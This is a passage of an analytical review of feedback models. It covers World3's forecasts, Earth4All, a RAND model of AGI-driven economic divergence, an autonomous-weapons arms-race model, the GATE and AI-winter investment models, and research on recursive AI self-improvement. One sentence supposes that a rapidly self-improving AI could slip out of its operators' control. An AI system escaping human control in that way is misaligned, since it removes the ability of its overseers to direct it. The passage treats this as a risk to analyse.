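Turner later looked for such evidence in the oil industry. Studies suggested that oil producers got 10 to 20 units of energy for each unit they used, so extraction took 5% to 10% of the energy produced. If extraction takes the same share of capital as it does of energy, this agrees with World3's figure for a half-used resource. This is a useful check on the mechanism, but it mostly confirms the flat part of the curve, and the steep part is still an assumption.

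Small changes to the model's parameters can also shift the downturn considerably. Earlier critics had altered three industrial parameters by 10% from 1970 onwards. When Turner repeated this, industrial output per head stayed constant for decades before it declined. Turner counts the result in the model's favour because the collapse still came, but decades of stable living standards are a very different forecast for the next thirty years. Nebel and colleagues are more cautious and describe the model's connections as "only valid for the rising edge".

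### The case for the model

World3's standard run was fixed in the early 1970s, and thirty years later it was within about 5% of the data for population, food per head and industrial output per head. Extending the trends of the time would have been less accurate. World population was growing by about 2% a year in 1970, and thirty more years at that rate would have overshot the true figure for 2000 by roughly a tenth. World3 avoided this error because its birth rate falls as incomes rise.

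Turner argues that such a result is unlikely to be luck, because the model's sectors all affect one another and a serious flaw in one should spoil the fit in several others. In the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), Herrington, who trained in econometrics, could not name another model that had forecast as accurately over several decades.

This is good evidence that World3 captured the main forces behind twentieth-century growth. But Turner's argument is weaker than it seems, because the population total hid errors in births and deaths. None of these studies compared World3 with a simpler model that has the same slowing growth but no collapse, so they don't show whether the disputed parts of World3 add anything.

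### The predicted turning points

*Is Global Collapse Imminent?* reports that in the standard run, industrial output per head starts to fall sharply in about 2015, the death rate rises from about 2020, and population falls by about half a billion per decade from about 2030. Turner's industrial data stopped in 2007, so the paper could not show whether the decline in industrial output had begun.

The economist John Quiggin did not believe Turner's claim. In *Is global collapse imminent?*, a blog post first published in 2014, Quiggin (2015) invited anyone who agreed with Turner to predict that industrial output per head would fall by at least 5% in or about 2015 and then decline steeply. One reader objected that it was unfair to demand such precision of a forty-year-old study. Quiggin replied that Turner was the one treating the date as meaningful.

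The decline did not happen and, according to SUFE's *New Report Tracks Advances and Gaps in Industry-Related SDG 9 Targets*, the United Nations' industrial agency reported in 2025 that manufacturing output per head had reached an inflation-adjusted record of $1,936. EFFRA's *Global Industrial Trends and Europe’s Position* (2026) cites the agency's figure of nearly 3% for manufacturing growth in 2024, well above population growth. IMF data for the first quarter of 2026 show industrial production still rising, almost entirely because of emerging and developing economies. S&P Global (2026) found that the second quarter was the strongest for world factories since 2021, although the companies surveyed had become less optimistic and were employing fewer people.

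The other predictions are harder to judge. The death rate rose in 2020, for the first time since 1964, but that was the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, which has no counterpart in World3. Food per person was still rising in the latest data that Herrington used. World population has passed 8 billion and is still growing, and its predicted peak is a few years away.

The standard run's date for industry was therefore wrong by at least a decade so far. A defender can reply that the 1972 book warned against reading exact years off its graphs. Turner also ran a version in which new technology keeps oil and gas cheap to extract for longer. In that run, industrial output falls at about 2030 instead, and more steeply. Nebel and colleagues' window also ends in 2030. If industrial output per head is still rising in the mid-2030s, both later versions will have been wrong too.

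### Earth4All

Sandrine Dixson-Declève and colleagues introduced Earth4All, a successor to World3, in 2022 for the fiftieth anniversary of *The Limits to Growth*. It is also a system dynamics model, but it divides the world into regions, adds a measure of inequality and social tension, and covers the causes and effects of climate change much more fully.

The regions and the measure of inequality address a gap in World3. Branderhorst noted that the number of undernourished people had been rising since 2015, even though the data showed no fall in food per head. World3 cannot represent both facts because it tracks only the world average.

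The two main scenarios are also milder, and according to Nebel and colleagues, neither has the sharp declines of World3. In "Too Little Too Late", climate damage and social tension increase and an index of wellbeing gradually falls. In "Giant Leap", a set of policy changes stops the deterioration. A gradual decline is easier to believe than a sudden collapse, but it will be harder to test. Statisticians count people and factory output every year, whereas whether wellbeing is slowly falling depends on what the index includes and how its parts are weighted.

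## A feedback model of two rival AI powers

World3 treats the world as a single economy, so it cannot show one country pulling ahead of another. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two rival powers, a leader and a follower, that use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all or nearly all the tasks people can. It examines whether the leader's early advantage fades or reinforces itself.

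Past leads have tended to fade. A companion post, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives the examples of British machinery and American semiconductors, where rivals eventually caught up. But AGI might help its owner build better AGI, or earn money to pay for more computing hardware. If these feedback loops widen the gap faster than copying closes it, the follower cannot catch up through ordinary competition. Sytsma calls this a decisive economic advantage, meaning an advantage in income, not in military power or political control.

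### Three gaps and three equations

The model tracks the gaps between the two powers rather than the size of either. The technology gap is the leader's advantage in output per unit of labour, human or AI. The deployment gap is the leader's advantage in how much AI labour its economy uses per person. The hardware gap is the leader's advantage in the chips, data centres and energy that run the AI.

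Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of zero means the two powers are level, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. When investment adjusts quickly and hardware is ample, the income gap equals the technology gap plus the deployment gap. Because adding logarithms multiplies the ratios, a leader with twice as much of both has four times the income per person.

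Three equations give the yearly change in each gap:

change in technology gap = φ + λx × technology gap + β × usable deployment gap

change in deployment gap = ξ + ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap − τ × (deployment gap − hardware gap, if positive)

change in hardware gap = ψ + μ × income gap + λh × hardware gap

The first term in each equation is a temporary head start, which lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. The three λs describe how each gap affects itself. A negative λ is the rate at which a gap decays as the follower copies, buys or builds what it lacks. At −0.14, a gap with nothing else to sustain it halves in about five years. Sytsma keeps λz and λh negative but allows λx to be positive. A positive λx makes technology self-reinforcing, because better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, a process often called an intelligence explosion.

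The other parameters connect the gaps. AI that runs at large scale produces data and experience that improve it (β), and better AI is worth using more widely (ρ). A richer leader can build more hardware (μ). The last term of the deployment equation acts as a brake when the deployment gap is larger than the hardware gap. Only deployment that the hardware can support produces learning, so the usable deployment gap is the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps.

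Oddly, the brake depends on the difference in hardware between the two powers, not on the amount they have. If both had equal numbers of chips, and far more than they needed, any lead in deployment would still count in the model as short of hardware.

| Parameter | Range tested | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|
| λx, technology gap's effect on itself | −0.30 to 0.50 | Ageing of research knowledge (lower end); estimates for automated AI research (upper end) |
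| λz, decay of the deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 | Spread of smartphones |
| λh, decay of the hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 | Building times for chip factories and data centres |
| β, learning from deployment | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| ρ, effect of technology on deployment | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| τ, strength of the hardware brake | 0.1 to 0.9 | Wide range chosen for exploration |
| μ, reinvestment in hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | Current cloud spending up to a wartime scale of investment |

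### When a lead grows

Once the head starts are over, nothing in the first equation reduces the technology gap if λx is positive, so the gap grows whatever happens to hardware and investment.

If λx is negative, the lead can still grow through the connections between the gaps. When hardware is ample, the technology gap widens if learning from deployment outweighs decay. For this, the deployment gap has to be more than |λx| / β times the technology gap. The deployment gap widens as long as it is less than ρ / |λz| times the technology gap. Both gaps can widen together only if the first number is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

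β × ρ > λx × λz

Learning from deployment, multiplied by its return effect, must exceed the product of the two decay rates. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel.

When hardware is scarce, the loop runs through the leader's income instead. A richer leader builds more hardware, which allows more learning, which improves its technology and raises its income again. The same reasoning gives

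β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

Sytsma calls this loop a hardware moat, because the shortage that slows the leader can also keep the follower behind.

Sytsma's illustrative "stable gap" scenario shows how much hardware matters. It sets all three λs to −0.15, β to 0.2, ρ to 0.4 and μ to 0.05. The last row of the table raises μ to 0.07, which is not part of Sytsma's scenario.

| Condition | Strength of the loop | Strength of decay | Lead |
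|---|---|---|---|
| Ample hardware | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 | Grows |
| Scarce hardware | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 | 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015 | Shrinks |
| Scarce hardware, more reinvestment | 0.2 × 0.07 = 0.014 | 0.15 × 0.08 = 0.012 | Grows |

Sytsma's report does not solve the equations directly, but doing so also shows how fast the gaps change. With ample hardware, the gaps in this scenario eventually double about every five years. Because the gaps are logarithms, successive doublings take a leader from 1.65 times the follower's level to 2.7 times, then 7.4 times, then 55 times. With scarce hardware, the lead takes about 30 years to halve. Hardware would not stay ample for long, however, because the hardware gap settles at only about 30% of the deployment gap while the lead grows. Hardware then becomes scarce and the lead stops growing.

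Sytsma finds that slow investment delays the growth of the income gap but cannot stop a technology gap that is already self-reinforcing.

### The 4,000 runs

Sytsma combined four lengths of head start with fast or slow investment and ran each of the eight combinations 500 times. Each run covered 20 years and used parameters drawn independently and evenly from their ranges. A run counts as converging if its parameters satisfy the conditions for a shrinking lead, and as diverging otherwise.

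About 21% of the runs converged. Another 51%, or 2,024 runs, reached a hundredfold income gap within the 20 years, which requires the leader to outgrow the follower by about 26% a year on average. The remaining 28% diverged without reaching that gap, and the leader's income in these runs averaged only about 1.3 times the follower's at the end. A run can therefore count as a decisive economic advantage even when the two powers' incomes are still fairly close after 20 years.

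| Length of head start | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but had little effect on the share of runs that converged, which stayed between 20% and 24%. The share changed little because the thresholds do not depend on the head start.

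Of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had self-reinforcing technology. The hardware moat accounted for 80 and the development flywheel for two. According to the companion post, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and about 14.5 years without it.

The flywheel's condition is easy to meet, but hardware limits make the flywheel rare. With β and ρ drawn from 0 to 1, the flywheel's inequality holds in about 86% of the draws with negative λx (Sytsma does not give this figure). Sytsma explains that growing deployment usually reaches the hardware limit, and after that the lead can grow only if the leader reinvests enough of its income.

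### What the follower can do

Sytsma then tested whether the follower could still prevent a hundredfold gap once the leader was five times as rich. One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to expand. Its medium version cuts β and μ by 20%, raises τ by 40%, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. The other, "ecosystem containment", uses standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. Its medium version cuts β by 10% and ρ by 20%, and lowers λz by 0.02. For both policies, the changes are half as large in the weak version and 1.5 times as large in the strong version.

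The table gives the share of runs that no longer reached a hundredfold gap by year 20.

| Policy | Self-reinforcing technology | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

The last column is based on only about 80 runs. Where strong denial failed to prevent the gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-reinforcing technology and 6.9 years without.

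Sytsma attributes the difference to the policies acting mainly on deployment and hardware, while self-reinforcing technology widens the gap at its source. The size of the assumed changes probably matters as much. The three versions of denial lower λx by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. The positive values of λx are spread evenly up to 0.50, so these changes would turn 4%, 8% and 12% of them negative, close to the 3.0%, 6.2% and 11.5% of runs that escaped. A policy that slowed the leader's AI research more would presumably do better, so the experiment doesn't show that an intelligence explosion is unstoppable.

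Sytsma also concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial prevents about 25% of hundredfold gaps if the follower acts early enough. It fits the other runs less well, because in them strong denial at a fivefold gap works three times as often as weak denial, and about as well as strong denial somewhat earlier.

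In the model, both policies also cost nothing, and the leader never retaliates. In reality, a follower with a fifth of the leader's income might struggle to control the leader's supply of chips.

### How far the ranges decide the result

In the companion post, Sytsma writes that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions", because 40% to 60% of simulations reached the hundredfold gap. That depends on whether self-reinforcing technology is itself an exceptional assumption.

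The range for λx runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so technology is self-reinforcing (λx above zero) in 62.5% of draws, and all of those draws diverge. For the other 37.5%, applying the scarce-hardware condition directly to the ranges gives a shrinking lead about 53% of the time, or in 20% of all draws. This calculation is not in Sytsma's report. The simulations gave 21%, so the split between converging and diverging runs follows almost entirely from the table of ranges.

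The runs can also be used to estimate how often a hundredfold gap would occur if self-reinforcing technology were less common. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those (78%) reached a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so (5%) did. The next table keeps these rates and changes only how often λx is positive. The first row is Sytsma's result, and the other rows are new calculations.

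| Draws with self-reinforcing technology | Runs that converge | Runs with a hundredfold gap | Share of those with self-reinforcing technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | 21% | 51% | 96% |
| 25% | 42% | 24% | 83% |
| 10% | 51% | 13% | 61% |
| 0% | 56% | 5% | 0% |

Someone who gives self-reinforcing technology a one-in-ten chance should therefore expect a hundredfold gap in about 13% of runs instead of 51%. Sytsma found that changing the share of income going to capital, or using a fiftyfold threshold instead of a hundredfold one, barely changed the results, which depend far more on the range of λx.

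The upper end of that range is also shaky. Sytsma starts from an estimate that progress in AI software is equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, or 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. Sytsma then assumes that automated research makes this progress four times as fast, that half of it counts towards the technology gap, and that a quarter of the leader's gain survives copying. The result is 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.50.

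But this is a steady rate, which would widen the technology gap by about 0.5 every year. In the model, λx multiplies the gap, so the gap widens faster as it grows. A leader who starts with a gap of 0.5 and gains a steady 0.5 a year is about 245 times ahead after ten years. With λx at 0.50, the same leader is ahead by a factor with 33 digits. Both leads are more than a hundredfold, but the steady gain could end as soon as the follower automated its own research, whereas a positive λx keeps widening the gap forever. The estimate therefore supports a large advantage for the leader, but not necessarily an accelerating one.

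The thresholds are the most useful part of the work, and they do not depend on the ranges. Using them would require measuring how quickly rivals copy, how much AI improves through use, and how much of the leader's extra income goes into hardware. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that appeared to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. This is evidence of fast copying, but it does not show whether the gaps in deployment and hardware are also closing.

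The order of the mechanisms is also fairly informative. The gap between 78% and 5% would remain if positive values of λx were rarer, but it would narrow if those values were also smaller.

### What the model leaves out

Sytsma describes the results as an account of competitive pressures under idealised conditions, not as a forecast. The model assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so a power can deploy more AI without running short of people to work alongside it. When Sytsma relaxes this assumption in an appendix, the feedback loops that run through deployment are weaker while human work still matters, but they regain their strength as AI takes over that work. A decisive advantage therefore remains possible.

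The model also assumes that AGI does what its operators intend, with no misuse, misaligned goals or loss of control. This omission is serious in the runs with self-reinforcing technology, which produce nearly all the extreme outcomes. A country whose AI improves itself that quickly might lose control of it long before becoming a hundred times richer than its rival.

The model also keeps the strength of each effect constant. Sytsma notes that a larger gap might help the follower catch up faster, because it has more to copy, and that the gap could then become very large but finite instead of growing forever. The model leaves out trade between the powers, third countries and alliances. Reinvestment follows a fixed rule, whereas in some growth models of AI investment it depends on the expected return. The powers also don't decide how much safety to give up for speed, unlike the companies in agent-based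 models of AI races.

The equations also prevent the follower from overtaking the leader. All the connections between the gaps are positive, so a gap that starts above zero can shrink towards zero but never become negative. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by contrast, the follower starts six months behind, does its own research and can overtake the leader.

### Two nations in an arms race

Overtaking is common in an earlier model of military competition. *Modelling a Race for Autonomy* (Wilmes, 2023), a master's thesis written at the Dutch research institute TNO, simulates two nations that acquire drones and other autonomous military systems. Nation A is richer and starts ahead, but Nation B usually grows faster.

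Each nation estimates the other's arsenal, decides how far ahead it wants to be, and orders enough systems to get there. On its own, this is a balancing loop that stops when the nation reaches its target. But each nation's purchases raise the other's target, so together the two balancing loops form a reinforcing one. Two more reinforcing loops involve quality, because systems with more autonomy look more threatening. The model adds a rival that reacts, but it has no economic loops like Sytsma's, because GDP and civilian AI research grow independently of the race.

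Wilmes ran the model 5,000 times, simulating 30 years each time, and counted an arms race whenever a nation's defence spending rose by more than 50% within five years. This happened in about 40% of runs. *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities* (Wilmes and van Waas, 2024) gives the same figure in its results, although its abstract refers to "most" runs. The winner is the nation whose systems have the greater total effectiveness in year 30.

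| Policy | Runs with an arms race | A wins if there is a race | A wins if there is no race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 26% | 50% |
| Both limit autonomy | 29% | 12% | 49% |
| A obstructs B's programme | 10% | 87% | 85% |
| Each obstructs the other | 0% | – | 97% |

The limit on autonomy requires a human to approve a system's actions. It reduces the number of races but hurts A, because the nations can then compete only on quantity. Wilmes and van Waas conclude that A does best by restricting B's funding, skilled staff and components. In the model, these measures always succeed and cost nothing, so they look better than they would be in practice.

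The 40% of runs with arms races also include many implausible ones. In 29% of all runs, at least one nation spends more than 46% of its GDP on defence, and Wilmes reports that all of these runs contain arms races. Only about 15% of the remaining runs do. Wilmes still considers the model suitable for finding the conditions that lead to races, such as nations reacting quickly to each other, but not for predicting how much races would cost.

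The finding that B wins most races also depends heavily on how the model represents human control. To reflect A's stricter ethical standards, Wilmes gives it between 0.5 and 10 operators per system, compared with 0.01 to 2 for B, and A's staff also cost more to pay and train. Human control therefore uses up A's budget, while a system's effectiveness depends only on its technology and autonomy. Wilmes and van Waas suggest that A might reconsider its standards if they put it at a serious disadvantage. But the model could hardly have favoured human control, because it includes the cost of operators but not the mistakes they might prevent.

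## Models of AI investment and adoption

In Sytsma's model, a richer power reinvests in hardware by a fixed rule. Real companies decide how much to invest based on what they expect to earn. In one recent model of this decision, a planner knows how AI will develop and spends trillions of dollars before AI produces much of value. In another, investors instead respond only to current sales, which leads to booms and busts if they respond too strongly.

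### How GATE turns investment into growth

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, published the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (*GATE*) in 2025. It models the growth of the world economy together with the engineering of AI. In the model, investment funds computing hardware and research on better chips and algorithms. More computing produces AI that can do more tasks, which raises output, and part of the extra output funds further investment.

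The central stock is effective compute, the amount of calculation that the hardware can do in a year, adjusted for better algorithms. If new algorithms halve the calculation needed for a given result, effective compute doubles without a single new chip. The technical paper, also titled *GATE* (2025), gives equations that come down to the following at the default settings:

yearly change in hardware = new hardware − 30% of existing hardware

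effective compute = hardware × software efficiency

growth rate of software efficiency = constant × (research spending)^0.14 / (software efficiency)^0.32

Doubling research spending speeds up software progress by only about 10%, while each doubling of efficiency slows it by about 20%. Progress also slows as chips and algorithms approach their assumed limits.

In the model, the share of tasks that AI can do depends on the largest training run so far. It starts at 10%, begins to rise once a run reaches the equivalent of about 10^30.5 calculations, and reaches 100% at 10^36.5. Between those points, each tenfold increase adds about 15 percentage points. The largest run at the start of 2025 was about 5 × 10^25. The figure for full automation is very uncertain, and users can set it anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41.

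Output then follows a standard formula:

output = constant × labour^0.65 × capital^0.35

Labour combines the work that people and AI do on every task. The tasks are complements, so plenty of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. The parameter ρ sets how strongly the scarce tasks limit total labour. The table below, calculated here from the model's equations, shows the factor by which labour grows if an economy starts without AI and AI then does a third of all tasks in unlimited quantity.

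| Strength of the bottleneck | Displaced workers move to other tasks | Displaced workers cannot move |
|---|---|---|
| Default (ρ = −0.65) | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Much stronger (ρ = −5) | 1.6 | 1.1 |

At the default setting with mobile workers, output almost doubles before anyone builds another factory. This helps explain why growth in GATE speeds up long before AI can do every task.

The cost of expanding quickly is the main limit on investment. Under the default settings, adding 10% to the hardware stock within a year costs about a third more than the normal price, and adding 100% costs ten times the normal price. The model also caps total computing, because the Earth can only get rid of a limited amount of heat.

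### A planner who knows the future

GATE has a single planner instead of companies and investors. The planner divides each year's output among consumption, ordinary capital, hardware and research to maximise people's long-run welfare. The computer optimises the plan over about 160 simulated years and outputs the first 80. The planner knows from the start how much computing each task will require.

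With this knowledge, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output, and the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) attribute the size of the investment to the value of the labor AI could replace. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, so it is worth spending a great deal to automate their work a few years sooner. Growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks.

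Potlogea and Ho themselves consider 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. The hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast that reviewed GATE, were also startled by it. The technical paper estimates that the major AI firms spent about $200 billion in 2024, roughly a hundredth of what the planner chose.

Epoch AI's team added three optional changes to make the results less extreme. The first reduces the planner's estimate of what research will achieve, because a real company captures only part of the benefit of its discoveries. This barely changes investment in 2025. The second makes the planner unsure how far automation can go, with a 50% chance that it stops at 30% of tasks. Together, these two changes reduce initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. The third prevents displaced workers from changing tasks. With all three changes, growth is still 12% a year when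 AI can do 40% of tasks.

Potlogea and Ho cannot fully explain why the planner invests so much more than real investors do. They take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but accept that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. Such errors seem at least as likely an explanation as underinvestment. GATE leaves out the robots that many physical tasks require, the supply of training data, and competition between AI companies. It also leaves out AI's contribution to scientific progress outside computing, which would raise growth.

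The test of uncertainty in *GATE* is also weaker than it looks, because the true path always leads to full automation, even though the planner may fear that automation will stall. The planner therefore receives only good news and never learns that it has invested in unneeded hardware.

### Investment that follows sales

Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter*, start with the market for a single technology. It has three stocks: supply (x), unmet demand (y) and investment (z). A prime marks the rate of change:

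x′ = bz − dx

y′ = ry(1 − y/u) − αxy

z′ = αxy − cz

Investment creates supply at rate b, and supply wears out at rate d. Demand grows back towards the market size u at rate r, and falls as customers buy. Sales, αxy, require both supply and demand, and they draw in new investment, which fades at rate c. The parameter α sets how strongly investment responds. It also sets how quickly supply meets demand, but this only changes the units of supply and investment and does not affect whether the market is stable.

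The market can rest only where all three rates are zero. Supply stays constant when x = bz/d, and investment stays constant when αxy = cz. Putting the first into the second gives

y* = cd / αb

Roman and Bertolotti use b = 0.025, c = d = 0.05, r = 0.01 and u = 100. At α = 0.005, demand at rest is 20, a fifth of the market.

| Value of α | What the market does |
|---|---|
| Below 0.001 | Supply and investment die out |
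| 0.001 to about 0.005 | Settles at the resting point |
| Above about 0.005 | Cycles forever |

The cycles occur because sales attract investment immediately, but that investment keeps adding supply for some time afterwards. If α is high, investors add capacity so fast that supply is still growing after it has used up most of the demand. Sales then fall, investment dwindles and supply shrinks. Demand recovers slowly until sales pick up, and the cycle starts again. Investors in the model don't consider whether there will still be customers when the new capacity is ready. Forrester's appliance factories overshot for a similar reason.

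The threshold also depends on the size of the market, u. In Roman and Bertolotti's formula, u is in the denominator, so a market five times as large starts to cycle at a fifth of the value of α.

### Booms and busts among linked technologies

The full model has ten technologies, each linked to five others. A technology's market grows when the technologies linked to it are in greater demand than it is. A diffusion rate, σ, sets how fast the market grows, and the market can never shrink.

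With α = 0.001 and σ = 0.001, the network settles down. Raising σ to 0.005 produces irregular booms and busts. These are chaotic, meaning that a tiny difference at the start leads to a completely different path. Roman and Bertolotti ran the model twice with starting demand that differed by 0.01, and the two runs soon diverged. Networks with a few highly connected technologies become chaotic at lower values of α and σ.

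A single market of the original size would not cycle at α = 0.001, but the network does. The threshold formula suggests that even this weak response from investors is strong enough to cause cycles once diffusion has enlarged a market about fivefold. A market that reaches this size remains prone to cycles because markets never shrink in the model.

Roman and Bertolotti report that the booms eventually end with demand at zero, and they connect this to an AI winter, a period when interest and funding collapse, as they did after the expert-systems boom of the 1980s. But the equations cannot produce a permanent collapse, because when demand is tiny, supply and investment dwindle and demand then starts to grow again. The final zero must be either a very long trough or a number too small for the computer to store.

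Their policy advice also fits the model poorly. They recommend slower investment, open standards and more sharing of knowledge between fields. Faster diffusion leads to longer growth in a simpler version without supply or investment, but it sets off the booms and busts in the full model. They answer that open standards would also spread connections more evenly, which makes the network more stable, but they don't simulate this effect together with faster diffusion.

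The evidence that the model describes AI is weak. Roman and Bertolotti chose parameter values to illustrate types of behaviour and did not calibrate them. They compared the simpler diffusion model with trends in microprocessors and language models, where one measure levels off and progress elsewhere restarts growth. They compared the full model with 6.1 million trades in NFTs (digital collectibles traded online) from 2017 to April 2021. They made both comparisons by eye. Many models can produce irregular booms, and collectibles don't raise productivity, so a resemblance to NFT trading is weak evidence about whether AI investment will crash.

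### A smoother model of the United States

Investment can follow profits without producing cycles. *System Dynamics Analysis of AI's Socioeconomic Impact* (Moosavihaghighi, 2025), a paper for the System Dynamics Society, models the United States from 2000 to 2035 with six reinforcing and five balancing loops. In one reinforcing loop, AI raises productivity and profits, and firms reinvest the profits in AI. In another, automation holds down wages and concentrates wealth, which pays for more automation. The balancing loops include public resistance to automation, government training programmes, and job losses that reduce consumer spending and so discourage investment.

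According to the abstract, competition from DeepSeek's cheap models could raise unemployment to 6.5% by 2035. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for equal incomes to 1 when one household has all the income, would rise from 0.447 in 2024 to 0.52. With retraining, employment quotas and taxes on AI, unemployment would instead be 4.8% and the Gini coefficient 0.42.

The model matches past data closely, with typical errors below 3% for AI investment, wealth, unemployment and inequality. But its investment forecast is hard to believe. AI investment rises from $104 billion in 2024 to only $152 billion in 2035, or about 3.5% a year, after growing by about 15% a year since 2000. Even allowing for different definitions, the 2035 figure is below GATE's estimate of what the major AI firms spent in 2024. As in Rahmandad and Sterman's epidemic experiment, a close fit to the data did not guarantee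 a reliable model.

### What investors expect

The most important difference between GATE and Roman and Bertolotti's model is how investors form expectations. GATE's planner correctly foresees many decades ahead, while Roman and Bertolotti's investors look only at current sales. Real investors look ahead but can be wrong, which is enough to produce a bust. For example, if automation unexpectedly stopped at 30% of tasks, a planner who had been spending 15% of world output on AI would cut back sharply, despite having planned carefully.

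Rising investment is consistent with both models, but they differ on its timing relative to revenue. In GATE, spending comes years before the returns, whereas in Roman and Bertolotti's equations it can grow only out of sales. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) reports that AI firms' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, but that AI labs' budgets still come largely from outside investors who expect future returns. This counts against a model in which only current sales attract investment, though it doesn't show that the investors' expectations are correct.

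Other businesses expect far smaller gains from AI than GATE's planner does. In a 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. If they are right, AI's customers will take much longer to justify the spending than GATE's default run implies.

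The clearest test would be a period when revenue disappoints but AI keeps improving. Investors who follow sales would cut spending, while those who expect eventual automation would keep investing. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that investment can keep growing on trend until 2030, but lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons it might not.

Data on borrowing would help show how much disappointment the industry could survive. Neither model includes debt. A company that invests its own profits can wait longer for AI to pay off than one that has debt payments to make. Useful figures for 2025 and 2026 would include the share of AI spending financed by loans and bonds, when those debts fall due, and their interest rates. Cunningham and colleagues also want to know how AI labs' financing costs change when the labs' models improve, which would be a fairly direct measure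 of what investors expect.

### When progress in AI sustains itself

Investors' confidence also affects whether AI progress can accelerate by itself. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without any growth in outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers. They express the conditions for this using elasticities, written here as e(A→B), the percentage by which B rises when A rises by 1%.

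Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, C the capability of AI systems, and P the amount by which algorithms improve each year. With computing power fixed, progress accelerates if

e(A→P) + e(A→C) × e(C→P) > 1

The first term is the effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones, which is usually well below 1 because ideas get harder to find. The second is the loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and AI then helps improve algorithms. With invented values of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, the total is 0.7. Algorithms that are 1% better then improve by only 0.7% more each year, so the percentage growth rate falls. If the 0.5 rises to 0.9, the total is 1.02 and growth speeds up. Full automation of AI research is therefore not enough to speed up growth if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough.

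The second version adds money. Y is income, which can be a country's GDP or one company's budget. It buys training compute (T), data (D), computing for experiments (E) and computing to run AI researchers (K), and spending on each rises in proportion to income. If neither algorithms nor the loop through training compute and data could sustain an acceleration alone, progress accelerates when these three terms add up to more than 1:

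| Loop | Strength |
|---|---|
| AI improves its own algorithms | e(A→C) × e(C→P) / (1 − e(A→P)) |
| Income buys training compute and data | e(C→Y) × (e(T→C) + e(D→C)) |
| Income buys computing for research | e(A→C) × e(C→Y) × (e(E→P) + e(K→P)) / (1 − e(A→P)) |

For an AI company, e(C→Y) includes money from investors as well as customers. Investors' optimism can therefore strengthen the last two loops before AI earns much revenue, and their loss of confidence can weaken those loops while the technology is still improving.

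Cunningham and colleagues estimated only the first loop, because they expect the economic ones to be slower. They measured capability with Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Acceleration would be self-sustaining only if one more point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual increase is about 9%, based on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work. The loop therefore had about 60% of the necessary strength in September 2026, although it appeared to be getting stronger. The 9% could easily be wrong, because people are not always good judges of their own productivity. Sytsma's model depends on much the same condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

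An acceleration might also be brief or narrow. If AI speeds up only some parts of algorithm design, the other parts eventually limit overall progress. Software that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double its efficiency. AI could also become much better at improving algorithms, where results are easy to check, without becoming much better at most other work.

GATE leaves out the feedback loop in which AI directly improves its own algorithms. Software progress in the model depends on research spending, so AI can speed it up only by making the world richer. Potlogea and Ho note that, in GATE, a sudden leap in software would require the whole economy to grow by more than 1,000% a year. Under Cunningham and colleagues' first condition, the same leap could begin inside AI labs without any economic growth.

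## A feedback model of regulation and a pause in AI development

In most of the investment models, AI progress slows only when money or new ideas run short. A 2026 system dynamics model adds a political brake, in which harm from AI angers the public and governments respond by restricting further development.

The model began as a project at AI Safety Camp, a three-month online programme in which teams work on AI safety. The project's leader, Will Petillo, planned to map the routes to an international treaty pausing AI development, partly to help the campaign group PauseAI choose its strategy. The plan left open whether a treaty was the best option. *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, by WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, describes the resulting model, which covers regulation more generally.

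### Three layers and four loops

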